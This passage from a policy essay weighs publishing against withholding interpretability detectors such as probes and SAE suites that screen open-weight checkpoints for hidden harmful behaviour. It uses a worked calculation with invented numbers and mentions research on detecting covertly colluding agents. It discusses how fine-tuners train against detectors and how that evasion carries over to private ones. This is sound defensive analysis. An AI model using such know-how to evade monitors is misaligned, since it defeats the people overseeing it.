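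Tests like this need people with full access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, because an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't assess what happens when someone modifies the weights. For a probe, a full-access test can be small. The makers could give the probe to a few fine-tuners, count how many of their checkpoints pass, and count again after refitting it. But a test that takes more work than building the tool would discourage small teams from publishing, so a student's research probe may need only a warning that nobody has tested it against evasion.

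Testing a detector also produces attack material, which researchers can release on different terms from the detector. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), which studies how to detect AI agents that secretly cooperate, makes its detector and test environments public. It shares the strongest hidden messages and the program that found them only with vetted researchers who sign a use agreement.

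Publishing the method without the weights keeps the tool from people who can't rebuild it. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would release research papers and a general account of the design first, then a website or programming interface, and the weights last. That order assumes that the paper gives away much less than the weights, which is true for a language model or a large SAE suite but not for a lens. Withholding the weights also shuts out more inspectors than evaders in most cases, because evaders may need to rebuild only one dictionary.

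Delaying a release is useful only if someone uses the time. *Position* (2025) recommends that frontier laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models for outside safety research after a specified lag, partly for security reasons. If a reading tool were released after a similar lag, inspectors could use the time to test it on real checkpoints and prepare a second detector. Withholding a lens for six months would mainly delay research. A delay makes more sense for a detector that an inspector is about to replace, because the inspector can publish the old version once the new one is in service.

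Access on request resembles Soares's network, except that members would promise not to leak a detector or train against it. Whoever runs the network must check credentials, and Leibowicz and colleagues' concern about people in poorer countries applies here. Leaks are also likely in a large group. If 50 organisations receive a file and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The owner could avoid handing over the file by scoring activations on its own machines, but approved users could still learn something about the detector from the scores, and they might have to upload confidential activations.

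Keeping a private detector alongside a public one allows open research and still gives the inspector a detector that fine-tuners haven't practised evading. The second detector needn't take much compute. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) explains that probes add almost no compute to running a model, because the model has already computed the activations. Most of the work is in collecting separate labelled examples and checking that the two detectors differ enough to limit how well evasion of one carries over to the other.

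### An illustrative calculation

The choice between these policies depends on how many more checkpoints people would inspect with a public detector, and how much harm would come from makers training against it. An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two.

Suppose hubs and hosting companies receive 1,000 checkpoints, 20 of which hide something harmful. Two of the 20 makers would train against a public detector (the adaptive cases), and the other 18 would not (the ordinary cases). The detector catches 80% of the harmful checkpoints not trained against it.

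If the detector's owner withholds it, only the owner can use it, and the owner sees 20% of all checkpoints. The two adaptive makers can't practise, so their checkpoints are as easy to catch as the others:

0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 cases caught

If the owner publishes the detector, every hub and host screens with it. It catches none of the adaptive cases but 80% of the ordinary ones:

0.8 × 18 = 14.4 cases caught

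Publication catches 4.5 times as many cases, but the ones it misses may be worse. A maker who bothers to train against a detector probably has more skill, and more to gain, than one who doesn't. Let an ordinary case do 1 unit of harm and an adaptive case k units. Then the harm prevented is

withheld: 0.2 × 0.8 × (18 + 2k) = 2.88 + 0.32k

published: 14.4

Withholding prevents more harm only if 0.32k > 11.52, or k > 36, where k is the harm from the average adaptive case divided by the harm from an ordinary hidden fault. If an ordinary hidden fault costs customers $10,000, the average adaptive case would have to cost them more than $360,000.

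Now suppose the owner publishes this detector and also screens the same 20% of checkpoints with a private one. The private detector also catches 80% of cases that nobody has trained against it, but practice on the public detector may carry over. Let c be the share of its catches of adaptive cases that it loses for this reason. To keep the sums simple, assume that it finds no ordinary cases that the public detector missed. The harm prevented is now

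14.4 + 0.32(1 − c)k

and withholding wins only if k exceeds 36/c. If evasion carries over completely, c is 1 and the private detector makes no difference. At c = 0.5 the threshold is 72, and as c approaches 0 it grows without limit.

Experiments suggest some carry-over, but they don't provide a value of c for hubs. If c were 35%, the success rate against a privately retrained Magika, the threshold would be about 103, though an owner of the weights might do considerably better than those attackers.

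### Which assumptions matter

The calculation so far overstates the benefit of secrecy by assuming that withholding the detector stops adaptive evasion entirely. The two makers could build a substitute detector and practise on that. Let r be the share of adaptive cases that the withheld detector would otherwise catch but misses because of this practice. With no private detector in the comparison, the threshold becomes 36/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, withholding is the better policy only if an adaptive case does more than 360 times the harm of an ordinary one.

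The table changes one assumption at a time in the comparison between publishing the detector and withholding it.

| Change to the example | Withholding wins when k exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 |
| Detector catches 60% of ordinary cases instead of 80%, published or not | 36 |
| Owner of the withheld detector screens 50% of checkpoints instead of 20% | 9 |
| Published detector reaches 40% of checkpoints instead of all | 9 |
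| One adaptive maker out of 20 | 76 |
| Five adaptive makers out of 20 | 12 |
| Substitutes defeat half the withheld detector's adaptive catches | 72 |
| Published detector still catches 10% of adaptive cases | 96 |

The detector's accuracy cancels out as long as it is the same under both policies. The number of checkpoints that people screen matters much more. The case for publishing assumes that every hub and host would then use the detector. This is probably its weakest assumption, because hubs may not be reading activations at all. If nobody else starts screening after publication, publishing catches no extra ordinary cases and only helps the adaptive makers.

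The last row shows that a published detector can remain useful even after people train against it. If it still catches 16% of adaptive cases, withholding it can never be the better policy in this example, because screening every checkpoint at a 16% detection rate catches as many adaptive cases as screening a fifth of the checkpoints at 80%. A robustness test can measure the detection rate on adaptive cases before release.

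A wider search also produces more false alarms that someone has to review, which the calculation leaves out. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest checkpoints, screening all 980 produces about 10 false alarms, compared with about 2 when the owner screens a fifth of them. The calculation also omits the value of publication to research, and it holds the number of adaptive makers at two after publication, although an easy-to-use evasion program could raise it quickly.

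One formula combines the main influences. Let n be the number of ordinary cases and a the number of adaptive ones. Let S be the share of checkpoints screened after publication, and s the share screened by the owner alone. The threshold is

k* = n(S − s) / [a × s × (c − r)]

where c is 1 if nobody runs a private detector. The difference c − r measures how much publication adds to an evader's success, so it plays the part of marginal risk here. When substitutes work as well as the published file, c equals r, the difference is zero, and no amount of harm from adaptive cases justifies withholding the detector.

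### Choosing a policy for each tool

A probe that is easy to build and that nobody yet relies on has a high r, because fine-tuners can rebuild it themselves. With r = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 360. Inspectors could also build their own probes without publication. If this raised s to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 90, which is still high. Such a probe is best released with a stated threat model and a robustness test in proportion to its importance. Inspectors can then fit their own versions to each uploaded checkpoint and keep some of their labelled examples private. The same reasoning supports full release of a Jacobian lens.

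An SAE suite is much harder to rebuild, so r may be low and withholding could stop some evaders. But few inspectors can train a suite either. Suppose that r is 0, that only 2% of checkpoints would get an SAE-based check without publication, and that 50% would get one with it. The threshold is then

18 × (0.5 − 0.02) / (2 × 0.02) = 216

This favours full release. If nobody would screen with the SAEs, there would be no inspection to evade, and the research benefits would be enough to justify release. The makers should say plainly that passing a public SAE check is weak evidence of honesty. An inspector who wants to screen with SAEs could adapt the public ones to new data and keep the adapted copies private. They would still need to measure c, because a lightly adapted dictionary may fail in the same places as the original.

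Steering could change this conclusion for a highly capable model. If steering with a feature helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack more effectively than fine-tuning or abliteration, that feature might need to be released only on request. The capability proposals are relevant to this case, and DeepSeek's comparison with existing models would be a sensible starting point. The makers would still have to show that removing the feature from the public dictionary made the attack harder.

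The case for secrecy is strongest when the published detector would be a copy of one in use. If a hosting company already screens every checkpoint it runs, publishing its detector adds no inspections on its machines. S then equals s and the threshold is zero, so withholding is better for any amount of harm, provided that publication would help evaders even slightly more than a substitute does. The company should keep the weights, the detection threshold and the exact training examples private. It can publish its method and error rates, and let vetted researchers test the detector on request. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to the design, so the company should test the detector against fine-tuners who have a copy.

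If other hosts have no detector of their own, however, the sum has to include the checkpoints that only they see. The company can help them by publishing a different detector, trained on other examples and perhaps on another layer, while keeping the working one private. In the example, this raises the threshold from 36 to 36/c. The company can estimate c before the release by having its staff train several checkpoints against the public detector and score them with the private one. If most pass both, the two detectors are too similar and the company should change one before publishing. It can use the same test to decide when to publish a retired detector.
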